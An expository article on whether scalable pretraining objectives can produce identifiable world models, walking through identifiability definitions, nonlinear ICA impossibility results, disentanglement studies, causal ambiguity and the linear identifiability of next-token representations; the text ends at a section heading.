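# Can scalable pretraining with generic objectives produce identifiable world models?

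## What is an identifiable world model, and what does pretraining optimise?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned representation of an environment's state, together with a rule for how that state changes. An agent with a world model can predict the result of an action before taking it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed an early version of this idea in 1943, when he suggested that organisms survive by carrying working models of the physical world in their minds.

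Most large neural networks today are foundation models. Engineers pretrain them on broad data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, then adapt them to particular tasks. That objective does not describe the state of the world. A world model is identifiable when the data and explicit assumptions determine the hidden variables uniquely, apart from harmless changes in how they are described. Researchers disagree over whether generic pretraining can produce an identifiable world model.

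Researchers also disagree about what "world model" means. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) contrast a narrow sense from reinforcement learning (a learned function that predicts the next state, paired with one that predicts the reward) with a looser sense that covers almost any general-purpose simulator. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates models meant for understanding from models meant for prediction, and points out that a video generator can produce realistic futures while failing to preserve hidden state or causal structure. Identifiability concerns a model's internals, so realistic predictions are not enough to establish it.

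### The state, the transition rule and the effects of actions

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) uses the example of a robot at a table that holds a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The robot receives camera images and can push the blocks. For simplicity, suppose that only the red block's position $z_1$ and the blue block's position $z_2$ vary, each measured along one edge of the table. These positions are the latent variables $z = (z_1, z_2)$, the hidden quantities that give rise to the images. The camera, lens and lighting determine the generating function $g$, which turns the positions into thousands of pixel values, $x = g(z)$. The robot has access to $x$ but not to $z$ or $g$.

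An encoder $f$ is the part of the network that maps an image to a representation. Applying $g$ to $z$ produces an image, and applying $f$ to that image gives the composed map $h(z) = f(g(z))$. Nearly all of the theory is about $h$. If $h(z) = z$, the encoder recovers $z$ exactly from the image.

Most theorems assume that $g$ is invertible, so that an image determines the state. This is a strong assumption, because one block can hide the other and a single frame never shows velocity. Zidan and colleagues therefore let the encoder read the whole history of observations and actions, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* starts from a setting in which the agent gets only a partial observation and has to maintain a belief about the rest. Letting $x$ stand for a short clip instead of a frame makes velocities recoverable, but not always hidden blocks.

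A world model may contain the state alone, which is a matter of the encoder. It may also contain a transition rule $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$, which gives the probable next state. And it may contain the effects of actions, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, do(a_t = a))$, where the notation $do(a_t = a)$ means that someone sets the action from outside instead of waiting to see which action occurs. It is easy to confuse the transition rule with the effects of actions, because the transition rule already has actions averaged into it:

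$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t) = \sum_a p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a)\, p(a \mid z_t).$$

If the robot in the recordings nearly always pushed the red block to the left, a model that has learned this pattern predicts that red blocks drift left. The prediction is correct for that robot but useless for one that pushes right.

Recording the actions helps, but is not always enough to identify their effects. Suppose a human operator presses "push left" mostly when the table is tilting left, and the state does not include the tilt. Blocks then slide left after the command whether or not the gripper touches them. Kori and Russo give three conditions under which the recorded relation $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a)$ equals the effect of setting the action. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state, the recorded action must be the same as the action one would set, and either the actions must be random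 or no unrecorded factor may influence both action and outcome once the state is known. If these conditions do not hold, the relation can be relied on only for prediction.

Their definition of a causal world model puts these parts together. It is a tuple of an observation space, an action space, a space of relational states for each set of objects that may be present, a probability law over all of these, and a utility function that scores actions and states against a goal. The relational state $r_t$ holds each object's attributes (position, colour, velocity) and the relations between pairs, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. The prediction of the next image then splits into factors:

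$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = \iint P(x_{t+1} \mid r_{t+1})\, P(r_{t+1} \mid r_t, a_t)\, P(r_t \mid x_t)\; dr_t\, dr_{t+1}.$$

From right to left, the factors represent inferring the state from the image, updating the state according to the action, and rendering the next image. The paper contains no algorithm or experiment, so the factorisation is best treated as a way to keep these steps distinct. This is useful because data may determine one factor but not another. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines identifiability separately for the state and the controlled transition.

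### What it means for data to determine a model

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. In the strict definition that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, set out, the model is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

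A model is identifiable if no two parameter values produce the same distribution of observations. If a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, enough tosses reveal $\theta$, so the model is identifiable. If a computer program instead draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give heads about 84% of the time, so no number of runs can distinguish them. A better learning algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method that estimates it.

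The ratio is still recoverable in the second case. We can therefore weaken the definition by treating some parameter values as equivalent, written $\theta_1 \sim \theta_2$, and requiring only that equal distributions imply equivalent parameters. The program is then identifiable up to multiplying $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same positive number.

Kori and Russo apply this version to world models, requiring that any two candidate models that induce the same observable distribution under a given data regime be equivalent. The data regime matters because video with recorded pushes can separate models that passive video cannot. Two candidate models might store the red and the blue block in opposite slots. If one also swaps which slot each push affects, the two models make the same predictions and decisions, so it makes sense to treat them as equivalent.

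The definition over parameters and the map $h$ describe the same thing. Suppose a learned model has generating function $\tilde g$ and matches the distribution of images exactly. Its encoder is $\tilde g^{-1}$, so $h = \tilde g^{-1} \circ g$. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the requirement, in which an encoder $f$ identifies the latent variables up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations if $f \circ g = h$ for some $h$ in $\mathcal{G}$. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines when a representation "learns the world model" in almost the same words.

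Much of the later argument depends on the difference between these uses. Identifiability guarantees that every model that fits perfectly has an $h$ inside the class. Without that guarantee, a particular trained encoder can still have such an $h$ and recover the positions of the blocks.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Everything is identifiable if the class of permitted transformations is wide enough, so a claim of identifiability is more informative when the class is narrower. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) makes this point in passing, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes choosing the class as how one specifies exactly which indeterminacies remain. Four classes recur, and the blocks show what a user could still do under each.

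If $h$ can be **any invertible map**, it may bend and twist the space of positions as long as no two states land on the same point. One example is a spiral, which rotates each point $(z_1, z_2)$ by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. No information is lost, so a user with many labelled images could train a nonlinear decoder to recover the positions, but the decoder would have to learn how to undo $h$ from the labels. When $g$ is invertible, the raw image is already an invertible function of the state, so an encoder that returns the image unchanged passes this test.

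In the **linear** case, $h(z) = Az$ with an invertible matrix $A$ (many authors also allow a constant shift). Without noise, three labelled images in general position would be enough to read both positions off every other image. The map preserves straight lines, so the point halfway between two representations corresponds to the state halfway between the two original states. Distances are not preserved, so if $A$ stretches the blue direction a hundredfold, a planner that looks for the shortest route in the representation will give almost all the weight to the blue block.

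In the **orthogonal** case, $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, which also preserves distances and angles. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that planning in such a representation gives the same plan at the same cost as planning with the true state, provided that the transition rule carries over and the costs do not depend on direction. But the user cannot pick out the red block's position. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates are $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, roughly the common position of the pair and their separation, so changing either one moves both blocks. A rule such as "keep the red block off the edge" is a cost that depends on direction, so the user needs labels to write it down.

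In **componentwise** identification, each coordinate of the representation is an invertible rescaling of exactly one latent variable, though the order may differ: $h_i(z) = k_i(z_{\pi(i)})$. A user can then edit the red block's position without moving the blue block, discard the blue block if the task does not involve it, or list which variables a push affects. A few labelled images are enough to find out which coordinate describes the red block and in what units.

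Researchers usually rank these from weakest to strongest in the order given, but the classes are not fully nested. For example, a componentwise map with a nonlinear rescaling $k_i$ changes distances that an orthogonal map preserves. Someone who only plans may prefer the orthogonal map, while someone who wants to explain or intervene on single causes will prefer separate coordinates. Kori and Russo conclude that one should aim for the weakest equivalence that still preserves the intended prediction, intervention or decision.

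It is also unclear in what sense the two positions are the true variables. Common position and separation describe the table just as completely, and physicists often use that pair. Joshi and colleagues give a sharper example, a circuit with temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so the four measurable quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A learner can correctly return either all four or just temperature and current. Which list is better depends on the task, so we cannot tell from the representation alone.

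### The losses

Pretraining uses a few objectives. In each formula below, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss $L$.

Language models minimise the cross-entropy of the next token, a token $w_t$ being a word or a piece of one:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\,\mathbb{E} \sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual next token. The same formula applies to images once a separate program has converted them into discrete codes.

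Contrastive learning starts from a positive pair $(x, x^+)$, two observations that the objective treats as views of related content, such as neighbouring video frames, along with $K$ unrelated observations $x^-_k$. With a similarity score $s$ and a temperature $\tau$ that sets how sharply scores count, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \frac{e^{s(f(x), f(x^+))/\tau}}{e^{s(f(x), f(x^+))/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(f(x), f(x^-_k))/\tau}} .$$

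It falls when the encoder places the two views close together and the unrelated observations further off.

Joint-embedding prediction also works on pairs, but without the unrelated observations. A predictor $q$ takes the representation of one frame, and the action if there is a record of it, and has to match the representation of the next frame:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}\, \| q(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \|^2 + \lambda R(f).$$

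Without the regulariser $R$, an encoder could reach zero prediction error by mapping every image to the same point, a failure called collapse. Methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues analyse, has no predictor and no action, and its $R$ pushes the distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian.

Masked reconstruction hides a part $x_M$ of the observation and trains a network $d_\theta$ to fill it in from the visible part $x_V$:

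$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\, \| x_M - d_\theta(x_V) \|^2 .$$

For text, the cross-entropy of the hidden tokens replaces the squared error. Diffusion models, the usual choice for generating images and video, mix an observation with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$ and learn to estimate the noise:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\, \| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,\; t) \|^2 ,$$

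where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains.

These formulas contain only observations, recorded actions, masks, noise and network outputs, not the latent variables $z$ or the generating function $g$. Therefore, if two different worlds produce the same distribution of training examples, every network has the same loss in both, and minimising the loss cannot reveal which world the data came from.

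Different internal representations can also produce the same predictions. Suppose a network computes its prediction as $d(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the representation. Replacing $f$ with $T \circ f$ and $d$ with $d \circ T^{-1}$, for some invertible $T$, changes the representation but leaves every prediction the same. The next-token, masked and diffusion losses score only the final output, so they are unchanged by any $T$ that the layers on either side can express. The contrastive and joint-embedding losses compare representations directly, so fewer transformations leave them unchanged. For example, rotating all representations preserves squared distances, but stretching them generally does not. A flexible predictor $q$ could compensate for some of these other transformations. Establishing how much these losses determine requires theorems, which need assumptions about the world.

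The objectives do make some assumptions. Using neighbouring frames as a positive pair, for example, assumes that the interesting part of the state changes slowly. But none of the objectives requires anyone to specify the state, and they scale because every text and video supplies its own targets. A loss based on the position of the red block would need an annotator or a simulator for each example. It would also need an agreed list of variables, which nobody has for web text. The losses are proxy objectives in the sense that people choose them because they are easy to apply at scale. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the open internet, with hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts, is the only source of physical data that is currently diverse enough, and that robot recordings will not catch up in the foreseeable future. This is a position paper's forecast, but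 it is hard to dispute given the current imbalance between the two sources.

### How to measure recovery

One can test recovery only where the true latent variables are available, as in a simulator or an annotated dataset. The commonest tool is the linear probe: take the trained encoder, freeze it, and fit a linear map from its representation to the known $z$ on some of the examples. On the remaining examples one computes the coefficient of determination,

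$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \| z - \hat z \|^2}{\sum \| z - \bar z \|^2},$$

where $\hat z$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar z$ the average of $z$. A value of 1 means perfect linear recovery, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. On fresh data it can drop below 0.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests componentwise recovery. As *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) describes it, one correlates every latent variable with every coordinate of the representation, finds the best one-to-one matching, and averages the absolute values of the matched correlations. Recent work still chooses the metric to match what the theory guarantees. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) reports MCC where its theory guarantees separate variables and $R^2$ where it guarantees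 only the subspace they span.

After the 45-degree rotation, a linear probe still recovers the block positions exactly, so $R^2 = 1$. But if the positions are independent and have equal variance, each coordinate correlates with each position at only $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the MCC is about 0.71. An $R^2$ near 1 therefore doesn't show that a model represents the blocks in separate coordinates.

A middling $R^2$ also shows little. In the synthetic experiments of Klindt and colleagues, a linear map from the raw observations, with no learned encoder, reached an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.78. An average $R^2$ can hide differences between variables. When Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a simulated two-jointed arm, using frames one step apart taken from the robot's own trajectories, the probe recovered one joint angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and the other with −0.03.

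Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics themselves, on artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance, and found failures in all of them:

- An encoder that keeps one latent variable out of ten and discards the rest still scores an MCC of 1.0, because MCC counts only matched pairs. For independent variables, $R^2$ drops roughly in proportion to what is missing.
- When the latent variables are strongly correlated with each other, an encoder that mixes them all can reach an MCC of up to 0.97. If the blocks always move together, a coordinate that tracks one will seem to track the other.
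- Pure noise scored an MCC of 0.83 when the representation had half as many dimensions as there were samples. $R^2$ stayed near zero in the same test.

The 0.83 figure for noise probably applies only to very small samples. The paper's approximation for the score of a random encoder with $m$ dimensions and $n$ samples is $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, up to a constant, which gives about 0.36 for 25 dimensions and 50 samples. The score therefore cannot depend only on the ratio of dimensions to samples. The paper's advice to run the metric on a random encoder first and report that score next to the real one holds either way.

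### What could settle the variables, if the loss does not

When many solutions reach the same loss, training still returns one of them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the starting values of the parameters, the optimiser or an explicit penalty. Zhang, Chen and Chen base their case on this bias, arguing that solutions that fit the data equally well need not be the same function, and that neural networks tend towards functions of low complexity. For example, a network could solve a task by mapping pixels directly to the answer, or by first working out where the blocks are and computing the answer from their positions. The loss does not distinguish the two, but a preference for simplicity might, particularly when many tasks can share the block positions.

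A bias always selects some model, but it selects the latent variables of the world only if they are simple by the network's own standard. Whether they are depends on the world as well as the network. More kinds of observation, more tasks and recorded actions can also each rule out models that a poorer dataset would allow. It remains open whether the data, the architecture and the training procedure can together determine variables that do not appear in the loss, and if so, up to which class of transformations.

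## Why does a perfect fit to the data not determine the latent variables?

A learner with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network can match the distribution of images exactly and still recover the wrong latent variables, because rearranging the latent variables can leave their distribution unchanged.

Let $T$ be an invertible map for which $T(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. A second model can draw its latent variables from the original distribution but turn them into images with $\tilde g(z) = g(T^{-1}(z))$. Since $T^{-1}(z)$ also has the same distribution as $z$, both models produce the same distribution of images. But the second model's encoder returns $T(z)$ when the true state is $z$, so $h = T$. A map that only swapped or relabelled coordinates would be harmless, but infinitely many maps preserve the distribution, and some of them scramble the state badly.

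### Turning latent variables into Gaussians and back

Hyvärinen and Pajunen published the basic result in 1999. Khemakhem and colleagues restate the argument by transforming the latent variables into independent standard Gaussians, rotating them, and then reversing the first transformation.

Suppose the table is one metre long, the red block's position $z_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the blue block always lies somewhere beyond the red one, with $z_2$ uniform between $z_1$ and 1. The two positions are clearly dependent. To remove the dependence, replace each position by its rank, meaning the proportion of cases in which the block lies further to the left. For the red block the rank is $u_1 = z_1$. For the blue block, compute the rank only among cases where the red block is in the same place:

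$$u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{1 - z_1}.$$

Wherever the red block is, $u_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $u_1$. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, to each rank gives two independent standard Gaussians. With more variables, we rank each new variable given all the earlier ones. The construction works for any latent vector with a positive density. We call the whole map $N$.

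A standard Gaussian vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions has density

$$p(v) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} e^{-\|v\|^2/2},$$

which depends only on the length of $v$. A rotation $M$ preserves lengths and volumes, so $Mv$ has the same density. Applying $N^{-1}$ then returns the rotated vector to the original scale. The full map is

$$T(z) = N^{-1}(M\,N(z)),$$

and $T(z)$ has exactly the distribution of $z$.

For example, if the red block is at 0.50 and the blue block is at 0.92, their ranks are 0.50 and 0.84, which correspond to the Gaussian values 0 and 1. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. These values correspond to ranks of 0.16 and 0.50, which place the red block at 0.16 and the blue block at 0.58. A model can therefore represent the original scene as $(0.16, 0.58)$ and still fit the images perfectly, because its generating function draws the blocks at 0.50 and 0.92 when given those numbers.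 The new positions also obey the rule that the blue block lies beyond the red one.

This result disappointed researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), a method that recovers hidden sources by looking for statistically independent ones. ICA works when $g$ is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. For instance, it can separate two voices if each of two microphones records a weighted sum of them. If $g$ may be any invertible function, independence no longer identifies the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues show this by applying $N$ directly to the observations. $N$ only rescales whichever variable comes first, so the first microphone's recording would count as an independent source. Absurdly, listing the microphones in the other order would give that status to the second recording instead.

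### A rotation that varies with distance

When the latent variables are Gaussian to begin with, rotating them all by the same angle leaves only the orthogonal ambiguity. But the angle can also grow with the distance from the origin, as in the spiral described earlier. In two dimensions, for example, rotate each point $z$ by $\pi$ times its length:

$$T(z) = R(\pi \|z\|)\, z,$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the rotation by angle $\theta$. The point $(1, 0)$ has length 1, so it makes a half turn and lands on $(-1, 0)$. The point $(0.5, 0)$ makes a quarter turn and lands on $(0, 0.5)$. The point $(2, 0)$ makes a full turn and stays where it is.

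$T$ does not change the distribution, because a standard Gaussian spreads its probability evenly around every circle centred on the origin and $T$ only rotates each circle. In polar coordinates, $T$ sends $(r, \varphi)$ to $(r, \varphi + \pi r)$. This map has Jacobian determinant 1, so it does not concentrate or spread out probability anywhere.

The map is far from linear. The point $(0.5, 0)$ lies halfway between the origin and $(1, 0)$, but its image $(0, 0.5)$ is not halfway between their images. A linear probe trained to recover $z$ from this representation would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.01.

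A larger multiplier distorts the representation more. If the angle is $100\pi$ times the length, $(1, 0)$ makes fifty full turns and returns to where it started, while its neighbour $(1.01, 0)$ makes an extra half turn and lands on $(-1.01, 0)$. Two almost identical states end up on opposite sides of the representation, and the fit to the data is still perfect.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

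In the late 2010s many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabeled images alone. In such a representation, each coordinate tracks one factor such as shape, size or position, which is roughly componentwise recovery. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can learn such representations without labels for arbitrary data.

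Their theorem covers two or more independent latent variables with a density. It guarantees an infinite family of invertible maps $T$ that preserve the distribution and satisfy

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. So moving any one true variable changes every coordinate of $T(z)$. The proof follows the Gaussian construction but chooses an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. In two dimensions one such matrix is

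$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and varying the numbers gives infinitely many others. If a method separates the variables $z$ perfectly, it completely mixes the variables $T(z)$. Since both sets of variables could have produced the same images, the method must fail in at least one of the two worlds.

The theorem adds little to the mathematics of 1999, as its authors acknowledge, but it applied to methods then in use. Most were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty keeps those variables close to a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians, and the variants strengthened or altered this penalty to encourage independent coordinates. But $z$ and $T(z)$ both have independent coordinates, so independence cannot distinguish them.

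Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the methods worked anyway. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants, seven image datasets and six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the models used the same convolutional architecture with ten latent dimensions, and the same optimiser and batch size. The images were simple and had known factors. They included small white shapes, 3D cars, and shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The researchers used six metrics to measure how well each model separated the factors.

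On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a good one.

A user without labels would also have struggled to find the good runs. Reconstruction error and the training objective showed no consistent relation to the scores, and penalty strengths that did well on one dataset did not reliably transfer to another. Settings chosen by their score did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached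 the same conclusion about selecting models without labels.

The theorem implies that many solutions fit equally well, and the effect of the seeds is consistent with that. But results would also depend on the seed if optimisation sometimes got stuck, and these models did not fit their data perfectly. The study is stronger evidence against those six methods than for the theorem, which is proved and doesn't need experimental support. It also provides little evidence about larger networks trained with other objectives.

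### Language models with the same loss

The examples so far concern models that make identical predictions with different internal variables. Language models can also differ in their visible behaviour despite having the same test loss, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue. They measure the gap between the true distribution of text $p$ and a model $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

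$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A text that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$ and contributes nothing to the sum.

The main example is a language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. Its strings follow a counting rule (equal numbers of a's and b's) and an ordering rule (no a follows a b). After the prompt aab, a perfect model must add one b and stop. The prompt abaa never occurs in the data because it breaks the ordering rule, but a network will still produce a continuation for it. One model might add bb, which satisfies the counting rule with three of each letter, while another might stop at once. Both can have a KL divergence of zero, because the loss doesn't depend on what a model does after abaa.

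To see what networks do in practice, the researchers trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on strings of this kind. They gave it eight-letter prompts that no valid string begins with and counted how often the completed string had equal numbers of a's and b's. They also trained two other versions with an extra loss on invalid prompts, so that one learned completions with unequal numbers and the other learned completions with equal numbers.

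| Training | Validation loss | Completions that obey the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, so the experiment illustrates the exact argument only approximately. The two modified versions also received examples that ordinary training would never provide, so they show that such models exist but not that ordinary training would find them. The ordinary runs are better evidence of what ordinary training finds. They differed only in their random seed, yet their accuracy ranged from 34% to 63%. An untrained network scored zero, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the improvement to inductive bias, since the loss does not reward it.

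If every sequence has some chance of occurring, which is arguably close to true of real text, a KL divergence of zero determines all of a model's predictions. But real models only get close to zero, and Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can get very close and still lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

They start from a distribution $p$ that provably has this ability and change only its answers to prompts made of $n$ examples. Suppose that after twenty examples of people and their nationalities, $p$ gives the correct answer for a new person a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20. The altered model $q$ gives them 0.44 and 0.46, so its top answer is now wrong. In their setting, the difference obeys

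$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] \le \log\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right) c^{\,n},$$

where $\delta$ is the new gap between the two answers (here 0.02) and $c < 1$ is an upper limit on the probability of a separator between examples. With $c = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, the bound is below one millionth. The longer the prompt, the rarer it is in the training distribution, and the less a wrong answer costs. The model $q$ is an artificial construction, and nothing suggests that training would produce it. The proof only rules out the inference from low loss to in-context learning.

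Two models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. For example, the function $f(x) = abx$ is the same whether its parameters are $a = b = 1$ or $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. But a small gradient step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. At the same learning rate, the step therefore changes the second model's output about fifty times as much. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which transformers with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

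### Why more data and larger networks do not help

More data give a better estimate of the distribution of observations, but they don't distinguish $g$ from $\tilde g$, because both produce the same distribution. Adding parameters does not help either, because a larger network can express more functions, which may include $\tilde g$ even if a smaller network could not express it.

A different kind of data can help. In the language example, adding strings that begin with abaa would determine how the model should continue them. For the latent variables, it often helps to add an auxiliary variable, such as a label or a time index, that changes their distribution, because $T$ must then preserve several distributions at once. For instance, the spiral preserves a circular Gaussian but not one that is twice as wide in one direction.

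Hyvärinen also makes an exception for time when he summarises the 1999 result in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers. He writes that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. Video has such structure, but it narrows the possibilities only if one assumes something about how the state changes. Otherwise one can transform the transition rule along with the state. With the $100\pi$ spiral, a block that slides smoothly would jump from side to side in the representation. A model that allows jumps could predict them perfectly, but one that permits only small steps could not.

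### Observation and the effects of actions

Even if someone tells the robot exactly where both blocks are in every frame, which settles the latent variables, passive recordings can still leave the effects of actions undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the standard example of two variables with a linear relation and Gaussian noise.

Measure each block's position from its average and scale it to have variance 1. In one world, the red block drags the blue one:

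$$z_2 = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is independent standard Gaussian noise. In another world the blue block drags the red one, with $z_1 = 0.8\,z_2 + 0.6\,\epsilon$. Both worlds give the same joint distribution, a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation 0.8. But if the robot sets the red block to $z_1 = 2$, the blue block moves to 1.6 on average in the first world and stays at its average of 0 in the second. A hidden tilt of the table, as in the earlier example, could produce the same recordings too.

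If the variables were not Gaussian, we could determine the direction of the effect from the linear assumption alone. Locatello and colleagues note that without such restrictions, infinitely many generative models fit the same observations, and any of them could be the true causal one.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems leave prediction within the training distribution untouched, because all the models related by a map $T$ agree there.

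They also assume that $g$ could be any invertible function. Stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness, and the 1999 paper proposed an identifiable version of nonlinear ICA that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. But such a restriction helps only if it is true of the world. Locatello and colleagues make the same point about inductive bias in general. The learner needs a bias to settle on particular solutions, and those solutions are right only if the data have a matching structure.

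The theorems make no distinction between functions that fit the data equally well, but training reaches some of them far more often than others. Reizinger and colleagues compare this tendency to a prior distribution over models with equal loss. For example, the $100\pi$ spiral needs a generating function that undoes fifty turns between the origin and a point one unit away. A network trained from ordinary starting values seems unlikely to find that function, particularly if training favours simple functions. A rotation of the Gaussians by a few degrees is much harder to rule out, because the generating function it requires may be almost as simple as the true one.

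## What does next-token prediction determine?

The maps $T$ of the previous section cannot be detected because a flexible enough generating function can undo them. A language model's last step is less flexible. It scores every possible next token by applying a linear operation to the model's representation of the text so far, and a linear operation can undo only linear changes to that representation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses this restriction to prove a theorem about any two models that make the same predictions.

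### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let $x$ be the text so far, called the context, and let $f(x)$ be the vector of $m$ numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The model also stores a vector $u_y$ of the same length for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. It converts the inner products of these vectors into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top u_{y'})}.$$

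The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare each token with a fixed reference token $y_0$:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)^\top (u_y - u_{y_0}).$$

Now choose $m$ tokens besides the reference. Let $U$ be the square matrix whose columns are the differences $u_y - u_{y_0}$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the list of the $m$ log-ratios. Then $U^\top f(x) = \ell(x)$. A second model with representation $\tilde f$ and token differences $\tilde U$ has the same log-ratios if it gives the same probabilities, so $\tilde U^\top \tilde f(x) = \ell(x)$ as well. If both matrices are invertible,

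$$\tilde f(x) = (\tilde U^\top)^{-1} U^\top f(x).$$

The matrix multiplying $f(x)$ does not depend on $x$, so the same invertible linear map converts one model's representation into the other's for every context.

For example, suppose the context is "the robot pushes the" and the vocabulary is "table", "red" and "blue". Both models make "red" four times as probable as "table", and "blue" twice as probable. With "table" as the reference, the log-ratios are 1.39 and 0.69. If the first model's token differences are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, its representation must be $(1.39, 0.69)$. If the second model's are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, its representation must be $(1.04, 0.35)$. Subtracting half the second coordinate from the first, then halving the second, converts the first model's representation into the second model's. The same steps work for any other context.

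A spiral applied to the last layer would change the log-ratios, and changing the token vectors could not restore them. The argument does not apply to earlier layers, because the layers after them are nonlinear and might undo a nonlinear change.

Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3 and the masked language model BERT among the models the formula covers, along with ordinary image classifiers and some contrastive methods.

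They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to test how closely trained networks match the theorem. CCA finds the linear maps that best align two sets of vectors and gives the average correlation after alignment. A score of 1 means that each set is a linear transformation of the other. In a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions, two networks learned to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, and their score approached 1 after about 4,000 training steps. On small photographs, where networks had to match the top of an image with its bottom, the score rose with more training, more data and more hidden units.

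Roeder and colleagues also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers correlated more strongly across models than the three earlier layers tested, as the theory would suggest. This evidence is indirect because the theorem does not strictly apply to these models, which have representations of different sizes and do not make identical predictions.

### When the tokens do not span the representation

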